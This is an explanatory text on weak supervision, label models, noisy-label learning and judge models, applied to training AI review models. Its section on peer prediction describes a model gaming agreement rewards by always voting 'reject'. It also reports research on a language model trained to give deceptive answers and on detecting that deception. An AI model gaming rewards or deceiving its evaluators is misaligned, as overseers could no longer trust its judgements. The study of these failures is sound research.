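Suppose a company wants a review model that flags risky code changes, and has 50,000 unlabelled past changes. Its engineers begin by writing labelling functions. Each is a short program that votes on a change, or abstains if its rule does not cover that change. One function votes "risky" if a change alters a database query and adds no test. Another votes "safe" if a change touches only comments. A third runs an existing bug-finding tool and votes "risky" if the tool gives a warning. The engineers do not need to know how accurate any of the functions is.

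A label model then estimates the functions' accuracies from how they agree and disagree, as Dawid and Skene did with people. It combines the votes on each change into a probabilistic label, such as an 85 percent chance that the change is risky. Snorkel's users can write functions whose errors are correlated, but these correlations are hard to estimate well.

Finally, the engineers train an end model on these labels. Ordinary training would round 0.85 up to a definite "risky". A noise-aware loss keeps the uncertainty. If p is the label model's probability that a change is risky and q is the end model's, the loss for that change is

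−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The loss is smallest when the end model's probability q equals the label p. Each training step moves the model's log-odds in proportion to p − q. While the model is undecided, at q = 0.5, a label of 0.85 moves the log-odds seven times as far as a label of 0.55, so doubtful labels have little influence. Because the end model reads the code rather than the votes, it can judge changes on which every labelling function abstained. It can also be more accurate than the merged labels.

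*Data Programming* offered only anecdotal evidence that experts find this easier than labelling by hand. Ratner, Bach and colleagues tested it in a user study. Subject-matter experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel, and predictive performance was on average 45.5 percent higher than with seven hours of hand labelling. In practical deployments and on four public datasets, Snorkel improved on earlier heuristic methods by an average of 132 percent and came within 3.6 percent of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

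The 132 percent must be a relative gain, because F1 scores range only from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.25 to 0.58, for example, would be a gain of 132 percent. The results also compare the whole system with other ways of building a model, so they don't show how much the label model contributed or whether a majority vote of the same functions would have done as well.

### Why three judges are enough

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Each vote is +1 for accept or −1 for reject, and the true label is coded the same way. The product of a vote and the true label is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong. For a judge who is right with probability p, this product averages a = 2p − 1. If good and bad papers are equally common, a is also the correlation between the judge's votes and the true labels.

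We can't observe a directly, but we can multiply two judges' votes together. The truth multiplied by itself is always 1, so the product of A's vote and B's vote equals (A's vote × truth) × (B's vote × truth). If A and B err independently, and each is as accurate on good papers as on bad ones, the average of this product is a_A × a_B.

With accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the three judges have a = 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average products are therefore 0.24 for A and B, 0.12 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C. Someone who knew only these three products could calculate

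a_A² = (0.24 × 0.12) / 0.08 = 0.36,

so a_A is 0.6 and A's accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80 percent. Dividing 0.24 and 0.12 by 0.6 gives the values for B and C. Two judges would not be enough, because a single product of 0.24 could come from 0.6 and 0.4 or equally from 0.8 and 0.3.

Once the accuracies are known, the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each judge by the log-odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)). The weights are 1.39 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.41 for C. B and C together have a weight of only 1.25, so the weighted vote always follows A and is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for majority vote. B and C still affect how confident the merged label should be. When all three accept, the probability that the paper is good is 93 percent, compared with 53 percent when only A accepts.

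A gain of 1.2 points is small for such a complex method. The size of the gain depends on how much the judges differ in accuracy. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and four others are right 55 percent of the time, the majority vote is right 72 percent of the time and the weighted vote 90 percent. If all the judges are equally accurate, the two methods give the same verdicts.

### When the estimates go wrong

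Shared errors are the most serious problem. Suppose A is right 80 percent of the time, B is right 60 percent of the time, and C copies B. The average product is 0.12 for A with either B or C, and 1 for B with C. The formula then estimates accuracy at 56 percent for A and 100 percent for B and C. A label model would therefore ignore the best judge and follow the copied votes, which are right 60 percent of the time.

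The same thing could easily happen with AI reviewers. The formula also works for scores if a single common factor explains the agreement between judges. With Baumann and colleagues' correlations for two AI reviewers and one human (0.49 between the AI reviewers, 0.15 between each of them and the human), it gives the AI reviewers a correlation of 0.70 with the truth and the human 0.21. With one AI reviewer and two humans, whose scores correlated at 0.14 with each other, it gives the AI reviewer 0.40 and the humans 0.37. The estimate for an AI reviewer should not depend on who else is in the trio, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.40 suggests that the AI reviewers share errors. However, if all the judges have the same bias, the estimates can agree across every trio and still be wrong.

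Differences in difficulty between papers have a similar effect, even when no judge knows what the others think. For the three reviewers in the earlier example, who are right 95 percent of the time on easy papers and 45 percent on hard ones, the average product is 0.41 for every pair. The formula therefore gives a = 0.64 and an accuracy of 82 percent, but their true accuracy is 70 percent. The estimate is too high because the reviewers agree so often on the easy papers.

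The method also needs most judges to be better than chance. Suppose A, B and C are right 20, 30 and 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the question misleads most people. They would agree with each other just as often if their accuracies were 80, 70 and 40 percent. A program that assumes most judges are competent will choose the second set of numbers, follow A, and be wrong 80 percent of the time. A few papers with known answers would usually expose the mistake, since A would get only about 20 percent of them right.

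Finally, the estimates need many items that the same judges have all assessed. With 100 shared papers, each average product has a standard error of about 0.10, larger than the average product of 0.08 for B and C. Conference reviewers assess perhaps four papers each, so they share far fewer than 100. A full error table for a ten-point scale also requires estimating 90 separate probabilities for each reviewer.

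A trainer can estimate the accuracy of groups of reviewers instead of individuals. For example, suppose votes are coded as +1 or −1, and the product of two reviewers' votes on the same paper averages 0.25 for pairs who declare high confidence and 0.09 for pairs who declare low confidence. If errors are independent, the square roots, 0.5 and 0.3, estimate each group's average accuracy minus its error rate, which gives accuracies of 75 and 65 percent. The trainer can then give confident reviewers more weight. Both estimates would be too high if reviewers discussed the paper before voting.

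### Reviewers, rules and language models as judges

Label models are better suited to labelling functions than to human reviewers, mainly because a program can vote on every item in a collection. Language models have some of the advantages of both labelling functions and human reviewers.

| | Human reviewer | Written labelling function | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | A few | Every item to which the rule applies | As many as the budget allows |
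| Abstention | Rare after accepting an assignment, though reviewers can declare low confidence | Routine | Possible if the prompt permits it |
| Changing the criteria | Requires new reviews | An edit and a quick rerun | A new prompt and a second bill |
| What the judge can assess | Arguments, proofs, significance | Mostly surface features | Many arguments, with errors that other models may share |

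Abstention helps a label model distinguish "I don't know" from a weak opinion. A reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge a paper will often give it a 5, the same score as a reviewer who thinks it is borderline. Being able to rewrite labelling functions is useful too. If one turns out to be wrong about database queries, an engineer can correct it and relabel all 50,000 changes, which can't be done with last year's human reviewers.

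### Label models against plain voting

WRENCH, a 2021 benchmark, collects 22 weak-supervision datasets so that researchers can test different label models on the same votes. No label model was best on every dataset, and majority vote was a competitive baseline. This is consistent with the arithmetic for sources that are about equally accurate or share many errors.

Chen and colleagues found a similarly small gain with language models. They had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions on facts, mathematics and following instructions. The same four models scored all the answers, and the system chose the answer with the highest combined score. Simply averaging the four judges' scores gave a mean result of 67.4 percent across four datasets, while weighting the judges by their estimated error tables gave 67.8. Weighting improved the result by 1.5 points on the harder of the two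 mathematics sets but lowered it by 0.2 points on the instruction-following set. The best single judge reached 66.4, so most of the benefit of using several judges came from simple averaging.

Changing how the judges scored the answers helped much more than choosing better weights for their judgements. Language models often favour whichever answer comes first or last, and they tend to repeat the same score when they see answers one at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore showed each judge the answers in groups of three, then in reverse order, and averaged each answer's six scores. In a test on 200 questions from each dataset, this raised the average from 59.7 to 66.8.

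Weights matter more when the judges' accuracy varies widely. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 verifiers, which are models that score whether an answer is correct. The best and worst verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a correct answer. Weights learned from a complete set of true labels beat a plain average of the verifiers' scores by up to 11.2 points. Learning the weights from only 1 percent of the labels reduced accuracy by 20.1 percent on average. Estimating the weights from agreement between judges is attractive when the judges are this unequal and there are too few labels to measure their accuracy directly.

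### Weaver

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, uses a small number of labels and the agreement among verifiers to estimate how much weight each verifier should get. A language model writes 100 answers to a question, the verifiers score each answer, and Weaver has to choose a correct one. It converts the scores into yes-or-no votes, discards the least reliable verifiers, and fits a label model to the remaining votes.

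Its equations extend the three-judge calculation to verifiers that make one type of mistake more often than the other. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, t_i the probability that verifier i accepts a correct answer, and f_i the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. If errors are independent, then

P(i accepts) = π t_i + (1 − π) f_i

P(i and j both accept) = π t_i t_j + (1 − π) f_i f_j.

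The votes give the left-hand sides, and a labelled sample of 1 percent of the questions, often only five to ten, gives an estimate of π. Weaver then searches for the values of t and f that come closest to satisfying the equations for every verifier and every pair. Subtracting the product of P(i accepts) and P(j accepts) from the second equation leaves π(1 − π)(t_i − f_i)(t_j − f_j). As in the simpler case, this is a product of one number for each judge, so three verifiers are enough in principle once π is known.

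The results below are averages over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers.

| How the system chooses its answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Takes the first answer | 68.4 |
| Takes the most common of 100 answers | 72.2 |
| Averages the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| A perfect verifier chooses from the 100 | 91.9 |

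The second method, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues call majority voting, counts answers without using the verifiers, so Weaver's 15.5-point lead over it does not measure the value of weighting. The fairer comparison is with a plain average of the same verifiers, which Weaver beat by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the dataset and the choice of verifiers. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute partly to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

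Verifiers behave differently on easy and hard questions, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored grouping the questions by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers that the language model had produced, with a separate label model for each group. Calculating this ratio seems to require knowing which answers are correct, so any result that depends on the grouping would rely on much more than the headline 1 percent of the labels.

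The researchers also trained a model of about 400 million parameters on Weaver's probabilities. It retained more than 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the total computation for a set of 100 answers by about 97 percent, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs. Their headline figure of 99.97 percent appears to leave out the computation used to generate the answers. The model's accuracy is good evidence that a small specialised model can learn to judge answers almost as well as a large committee of general models, at least when the new questions resemble those it was trained on.

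The labels were less successful for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Strict Verification*, a student project by Saad-Falcon and Juravsky, used the small model to pick high-scoring and low-scoring answers, then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to prefer the high-scoring ones. The training runs failed, and the students concluded that the pairs were noisy but contained a useful signal. One small project is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that labels good enough for choosing an answer are also good enough for training the model that writes it.

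### Judges turned into programs

Language models can also write labelling functions, which avoids the cost of having them judge every item. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) built PAJAMA, a system that compares two responses to the same query. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs, guided by ten criteria such as relevance, logical coherence and use of specific evidence. Each program scores both responses and votes for the higher one, or abstains if the scores are too close. The researchers then discard poor programs and combine the votes of the rest using a Snorkel label model.

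Committees of 8 to 21 programs agreed with the reference labels 78.1 percent of the time, averaged over five datasets. They came close to a language model with 13 billion parameters, which reached 79.7 percent, and were 47 times faster. GPT-4.1 reached 87.7 percent. However, the reference labels in two of the five datasets come from GPT-4, so these averages partly measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. On a dataset labelled by the majority vote of four human annotators, the programs scored 72.2 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 75.6 percent.

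PAJAMA does use true labels. In most datasets, it uses 500 labelled pairs to decide when each program should abstain and which programs to keep. This selection seems to matter a great deal, because committees of 50 programs drawn at random reached only 71.4 percent accuracy. By contrast, fitting the label model to 5 percent of the labelled pairs instead of all of them changed accuracy by less than half a point. Huang and colleagues tested several other parts of the system separately but did not replace the label model with a majority vote, so how much the model's weights help is unknown.

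The label model's confidence is useful, though. When the merged probability was close to 50 percent, PAJAMA could pass the pair to a language model. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 percent alone, and the combination scored 80.0 percent while sending it about a third of the pairs. The combination also beat the programs alone, so the language model could correctly judge many of the programs' doubtful cases.

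Because the programs are readable, people can also repair them. The researchers found that adding headings, bullet points and emojis to one of two equally good responses changed the committee's verdict in 23.1 percent of cases. After a coding assistant removed the programs' bonuses for such formatting, the figure fell to 13.7 percent. The repair was only partly successful, because the formatted response now won 53.3 percent of the time, up from 48.9 percent.

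Programs like these would be of limited use for reviewing research, because they can count citations or check whether a paper reports error bars but cannot find a gap in a proof. Huang and colleagues expect them to fail on some tasks that require complex reasoning. The programs may still be worth using as labelling functions for routine faults, with a person or a language model handling the rest.

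### Rewarding judges without knowing the answer

All these methods assume that judges do not change their behaviour in response to the weights. That is reasonable for fixed programs but not for a model in training. If a review model is rewarded for agreeing with other reviewers, it can learn to predict the usual opinion and ignore the paper. For example, when most papers are rejected, it would earn a good reward by always voting "reject".

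Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules designed to prevent this. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply one such rule to language models. Several participants answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just read receives

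log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

Suppose two reviewers examine a proof, and an expert gives a 30 percent probability that the second will report a gap in it. After reading the first reviewer's explanation of the gap, the expert raises the probability to 60 percent. The first reviewer's reward is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, so agreement that the expert could already predict earns nothing. If the first reviewer had written only that the paper was interesting but needed more experiments, the probability would have stayed at about 30 percent and the reward would have been about zero. A misleading report that lowered the probability to 15 percent would have earned −0.69.

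Under certain assumptions, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, which is unrealistic for reviewers from different fields. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker version for people with different beliefs, as long as there are enough participants and experts, and their beliefs come from the same population. Neither result rules out participants agreeing to lie together.

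The researchers tested the rule by training an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well. In other tests, direct judges did worse than guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

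The success of such a small expert is surprising, and Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who cannot solve the case alone relies more on testimony than one who can, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage, which makes the two easier to tell apart. The pattern is not perfectly regular, however. An expert of 360 million parameters gave the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80 percent of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44 percent.

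Detecting deception is also easier than judging quality. For individual answers, peer-prediction scores had a correlation with correctness of 0.19 at best, with a 500-million-parameter expert, whereas direct judgement by the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. When averaged by subject, the peer-prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Assessing a paper's importance is probably more like answering a humanities question than checking a calculation, so the mathematics results may be a poor guide to how the rule would work for that part of a review.

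Peer prediction can also fail when too many participants mislead. With one 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert gave better results, though they were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Honest reviewers who share a mistake are also a problem, because their reports still help predict one another. If none of them knows that a paper's test questions have leaked into the training data, a detailed report praising the results can earn a high reward.

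## Why a model can be more accurate than its training labels

Label models cancel errors by merging several judgements of the same item. A review model can also cancel errors across different items, so it may improve on its labels even if each paper has only one verdict. Suppose 25 papers have similar strengths and faults, and all of them deserve acceptance. Each has a verdict from a different reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time. The majority verdict will be right 98 percent of the time. A model that learns to give papers of this kind their most common verdict will almost always judge the next one correctly, even though about 30 percent of its labels were wrong.

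Real papers differ from one another, so the model has to work out from thousands of examples which features go with acceptance. The errors still cancel if four premises hold:

- Among papers with the same true label, errors are unrelated to the papers' features. For example, reviewers misjudge good theoretical papers as often as good experimental ones.
- Fewer than half the labels are wrong.
- The training set is large enough.
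- The model learns the pattern that papers share and does not memorise individual verdicts.

### A proof for accept-or-reject labels

Let q be the probability that a paper with certain features is good, meaning that its true label is "accept". The best possible classifier accepts the paper when q is above one half. Now suppose noise flips each label with probability p, whatever the paper. An "accept" label then comes either from a good paper whose label survived or from a bad paper whose label flipped, so its probability is

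r = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

r − 1/2 = (1 − 2p)(q − 1/2).

Suppose each label is flipped with probability p, regardless of the paper. If a paper's true label is positive with probability q, its noisy label is positive with probability r = p + (1 − 2p)q. When p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so r is above one half exactly when q is, and the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. For example, with p = 0.3, a paper with q = 0.8 has r = 0.62, and a paper with q = 0.3 has r = 0.42. The noise pulls the probabilities towards 50 percent but doesn't change the decisions or the ranking of the papers. Someone who knows p can recover q as (r − p)/(1 − 2p).

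At p = 0.5, r is one half for every paper, so the labels contain no information. If p were above 0.5, the model would learn to reverse every decision.

With more than two possible labels, the correct label only has to be more common than each of the wrong ones. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grows, if errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels and the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. This limit is 50 percent for two labels and 90 percent for ten.

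### The price in data

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples a learner needs. They imagine a customs official who wants a rule for recognising smugglers and learns from luggage searches, some of which give the wrong result. Suppose a rule is wrong about a fraction d of travellers, and each search is wrong with probability p. The rule disagrees with a search when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of

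d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p = p + d(1 − 2p).

A perfect rule disagrees with a fraction p of searches, and every other rule disagrees with more, so the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. However, noise makes the rules harder to tell apart. At p = 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30 percent of searches, and a rule that is wrong about 10 percent of travellers disagrees with 34 percent. Without noise, the gap would be 10 points instead of 4.

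The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap's size, so flipping a fraction p of binary labels at random multiplies the number needed by about 1/(1 − 2p)².

| Share of labels that are wrong | Remaining signal, 1 − 2p | Data requirement multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

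At an error rate p of 30 percent, 10,000 verdicts are worth about 1,600 clean ones, a factor of (1 − 2p)². *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, gives the same factor for a much wider range of models. Its bound on the error due to limited data is proportional to 1/(1 − 2p) and typically falls with the square root of the number of examples.

The factor describes how the number of examples needed grows with noise, but it can understate the increase caused by having any noise at all. For 1,000 candidate rules, an allowed error of 10 percent and a 5 percent risk of failure, Angluin and Laird's noise-tolerant method needs at most about 2,100 examples as p approaches zero and 13,200 at p = 0.3. If one rule is perfect and every label is certain to be correct, about 100 examples are enough, because a single disagreement with a label eliminates a rule.

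The same arithmetic supports collecting single verdicts on more papers. Replacing one reviewer's verdict with the majority of three, which raises accuracy from 70 to 78.4 percent, reduces the multiplier from 6.25 to 3.1, but each paper now costs three reviews, so the total is 9.3 reviews for every clean label replaced. (This ignores the cost of obtaining the papers.)

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to a set of correctly labelled ones. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits was still right more than 90 percent of the time with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so on average 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. Larger networks tolerated the noise better than small ones.

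The experiment also showed that noisier labels require more training data. To reach 90 percent accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The whole training set therefore had to grow from about 22,000 labels to about 510,000, or 23-fold. The inverse-square rule predicts a factor of about 21, since the share of labels certain to be correct fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51.

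However, Rolnick and colleagues found that clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones. They also tested only label errors that did not depend on what was in the image.

### Errors that favour one verdict

A conference with room for only a quarter of its submissions may reject many good papers but accept few bad ones. Suppose it rejects 40 percent of the good papers and accepts 10 percent of the bad ones, at random in both cases. The probability of an "accept" label is now

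r = 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.5q,

which is above one half only if q is above 0.8. A model that fits these labels perfectly will reject a paper that has a 75 percent chance of being good.

Natarajan and colleagues proved the general result that the model accepts only papers for which q is above (1/2 − b)/(1 − a − b), where a is the share of good papers rejected and b is the share of bad papers accepted. This cut-off is in the wrong place, but the ranking is still correct as long as a + b is below 1. In the example, moving the cut-off for r from 0.5 to 0.35 restores the right decisions. Weighting mistakes on accepted papers by 0.65 and mistakes on rejected papers by 0.35 during training makes the same correction. Accepted papers get more weight because "accept" labels are more trustworthy than "reject" labels.

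The correction requires either knowing the two error rates or tuning the cut-off on reliable labels. Tuning it for the best agreement with additional verdicts from the same conference would lead back to 0.5. Angluin and Laird showed that, when errors are equally common in both directions, the lowest rate at which any candidate rule disagrees with the labels is an estimate of p. But this assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect, so if the best review model disagrees with 32 percent of verdicts, some of that disagreement may be the model's own error.

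### Errors that depend on the paper

Noise does the most damage when the errors correlate with a feature in the model's input. A small example from Angluin and Laird can be adapted to papers. Suppose all the submissions in a field are good. Ten percent are replication studies, which reviewers reject 60 percent of the time, and the rest are original studies, which they reject 48 percent of the time. The correct rule, "accept everything", disagrees with every wrong label, and these make up 49.2 percent of the total, still under half. The rule "accept only original studies" disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2 percent. A learner that minimises disagreements will choose the second rule and reject every replication study, and more data will only make this choice more certain.

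The example shows that the error rate has to be below one half for each kind of paper the model can distinguish, not just on average. If it is, and errors within each kind are equally common in both directions, the proof applies to each kind separately and the accept-or-reject decisions are right.

The ranking can still be wrong. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10 percent of experimental papers and 40 percent of theoretical ones. An experimental paper with a 70 percent chance of being good then has a probability r = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 of being labelled good, while a theoretical paper with a 90 percent chance of being good has r = 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. A model that has learned these values of r will accept both papers but rank the theoretical one second, even though it is more likely to be good. This matters when a conference can accept only one of them.

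Experiments that flip labels at random can therefore make noise seem less harmful than it is. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an early language model, handled artificial label noise well but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text. Peer reviewers' errors are probably closer to the realistic kind, because a difficult proof or an unfamiliar method misleads some readers more than others.

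Deliberate errors do more harm than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li on an adversary who can choose both the examples and their labels. If the adversary controls 10 percent of the data, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below 10 percent for most kinds of rule. With random errors, a method can guarantee an error rate below 10 percent even if 30 percent of the labels are wrong.

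### Memorisation

The proof describes the best classifier for unlimited noisy labels. A real network with enough parameters can instead fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. It may then give a new paper the same label as the most similar training paper. If 30 percent of labels are wrong, that label is right only 70 percent of the time, even if the two papers always share the same true label. Using the majority label of the nine most similar papers would raise this to about 90 percent.

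Networks usually learn the shared pattern first. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* traces this observation to Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that networks learn from correct labels before memorising wrong ones. In 2022 Tänzer and colleagues divided BERT's fine-tuning into periods of fitting, settling and memorisation.

A likely reason is that correct labels push the model in a consistent direction. If a training step averages over 100 similar good papers and 30 have the wrong label, 70 push towards "accept" and 30 towards "reject", so the net push equals that of 40 correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their finding that networks were more robust to noise when each training step averaged over more examples. Once the model predicts "accept" for these papers, the wrong labels produce most of the remaining training error, and the model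 can reduce that error only by learning which papers are mislabelled.

Early stopping ends training before the model memorises the errors in its labels. The trainer regularly tests the model on papers outside the training set and keeps the version with the best score. If errors are random and equally common in both directions, this check can use noisy verdicts, because the version with the highest true accuracy also has the highest expected score. If errors depend on the paper, the check may select a version that has learned the reviewers' bias.

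### Fine-tuning language models on wrong labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained three language models to classify customer reviews as positive or negative. It used 10,000 training examples, flipped some of the labels, and tested the models on 1,000 reviews with clean labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
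|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training labels themselves | 100 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The model was more accurate than its labels in eight of the nine noisy conditions. The exception was Qwen2 with 40 percent of labels flipped. In theory, training at that noise level requires 25 times as much data as clean labels would. Accuracy also depends on which labels are wrong. For GPT-2, flipping 40 percent of the labels at random left accuracy at 82.3 percent, while flipping the same number on examples chosen for their influence on training reduced it to 75.5 percent.

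One good run on noisy verdicts is weak evidence that a training method is robust, because results at high noise levels can vary widely between runs. Four runs of Llama-2 with 40 percent of labels flipped, each using a different random seed (which sets, for example, the order of the training examples), scored 95.7, 85.1, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. The model wrote its answers as text, so a score far below 50 percent may include answers that were neither "positive" nor "negative". All three models tested are also small and old by the standards of 2026, and telling a happy customer from an unhappy one is far easier than judging a research paper.

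Wrong labels affect reinforcement learning somewhat differently, because the model learns only from answers it produces itself. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems, some of them labelled with wrong answers. If the model never produces the wrong answer in the label, all its attempts earn the same reward and it learns nothing from that problem. Training makes the wrong answer more likely if the model sometimes produces it.

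The difference between the two kinds of wrong label was largest at extreme noise levels. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 24.8 percent before training. With 90 percent of the labels replaced by answers the model would never give, the score still rose to 36.2 percent. With 90 percent replaced by wrong answers that it did give, the score fell to 21.7 percent. A review model that only answers "accept" or "reject" can easily produce both answers, so nearly every wrong label is of the more harmful kind.

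Yang and colleagues also saw early learning. When half the labels were wrong, accuracy at first rose at a similar rate on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems, then fell behind on the incorrectly labelled ones. In the runs with the more harmful kind of noise, the model's most common answer was soon correct on over 60 percent of the training problems, although only 50 percent of the labels were correct.

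The researchers used this to correct labels during training. When the model's most common answer to a problem stayed the same over time and became more frequent, that answer replaced the label. This raised the average test score from 35.5 to 41.9 percent. The method would be riskier for verdicts on papers. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be scattered over many values, so repeated agreement on one value is good evidence that it is correct. A model choosing between only two verdicts could just as easily become more confident in a bias learned from its reviewers, then relabel good papers to match.

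### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next move in human chess games. They capped the ratings of the players in the training games to test whether a model could play better than the people it imitated. The models trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, estimated from 300 games each against a chess program.

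The models outplayed the players they learned from only when they chose their moves at a low temperature. A lower temperature makes a model favour its most probable output more strongly. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position, and the rest divide equally between three blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40 percent of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, it plays the best move almost every time, which is something like taking a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot be better than the best player it learned from, because its expected result is the average of all those players' results.

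A review model can be more accurate than its labels if it always gives the verdict it has learned is more probable. Suppose a paper is good and 30 percent of labels are wrong. A model that picks its verdict at random according to the learned probabilities accepts the paper 70 percent of the time, so it is only as accurate as its labels. If it always gives the more probable verdict, it correctly accepts the paper every time.

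Low temperature helped most in a few critical positions, where it prevented blunders. However, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because these players' moves were less varied, and the variety of moves in their data did fall as the rating limit rose. A vote can remove weak players' mistakes because they make many different ones, but it would not correct stronger players' mistakes if they tend to miss the same difficult ideas. The researchers say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

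A model can also benefit when the reviewers who label its training data know different things. Suppose five reviewers each judge papers in their own field perfectly and guess elsewhere, and each field supplies a fifth of the papers. Every reviewer is right 60 percent of the time. If papers are assigned at random, 60 percent of the labels in each field are right too. With enough data, a model could judge every paper correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this type, but it depends on the reviewers guessing at random outside their fields. If the non-experts all favour the same fashionable method, they may outvote the expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its human sources, called skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. The proof that random errors cancel covers only denoising.

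### Scoring a model against noisy verdicts

A model that is more accurate than its training labels can still score badly against test labels of the same kind, so a low score against human verdicts doesn't prove that its judgement is poor. If the model is right about 90 percent of papers and 30 percent of the test labels are wrong, with independent errors, it will score 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent. Even a perfect model would score only 70 percent, because errors in the test labels limit the score in much the same way that noise in committee decisions limits how accurately they can be predicted.

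The score doesn't prove good judgement either, because the calculation works only if the errors are independent. If they aren't, very different models can get the same score.

| Where the model makes its errors | Score against the noisy labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only on papers with correct labels | 66% | 96% |
| Independently of the labels' errors | 66% | 90% |
| On every paper with a wrong label, and on some others | 66% | 36% |

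In the last row, the model repeats every mistake in the labels (30 percent of papers) and is right about another 36 percent. This is an extreme case, but a model trained on the same reviewers' verdicts is likely to share at least some of their errors.

If the errors are independent and equally common in both directions, the true accuracy is (score − p)/(1 − 2p). This estimate is sensitive to p. A score of 66 percent implies a true accuracy of 82 percent if 25 percent of the labels are wrong, and 97 percent if 33 percent are. Independent errors also shrink the differences between models, but they preserve the ranking on average. If 30 percent of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent score 66 and 62 percent. Errors that are not independent can reverse the ranking, as in the example with replication studies, where the correct rule scores 50.8 percent and the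 biased rule scores 52.8 percent.

A small set of papers with reliable labels avoids most of these problems. With 200 such papers, if a model's true accuracy is 90 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. Reaching the same precision with labels that are wrong 30 percent of the time would take about 3,100 papers, even with independent errors and an exactly known error rate.

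## Weak-to-strong generalisation and where human reviewers fit

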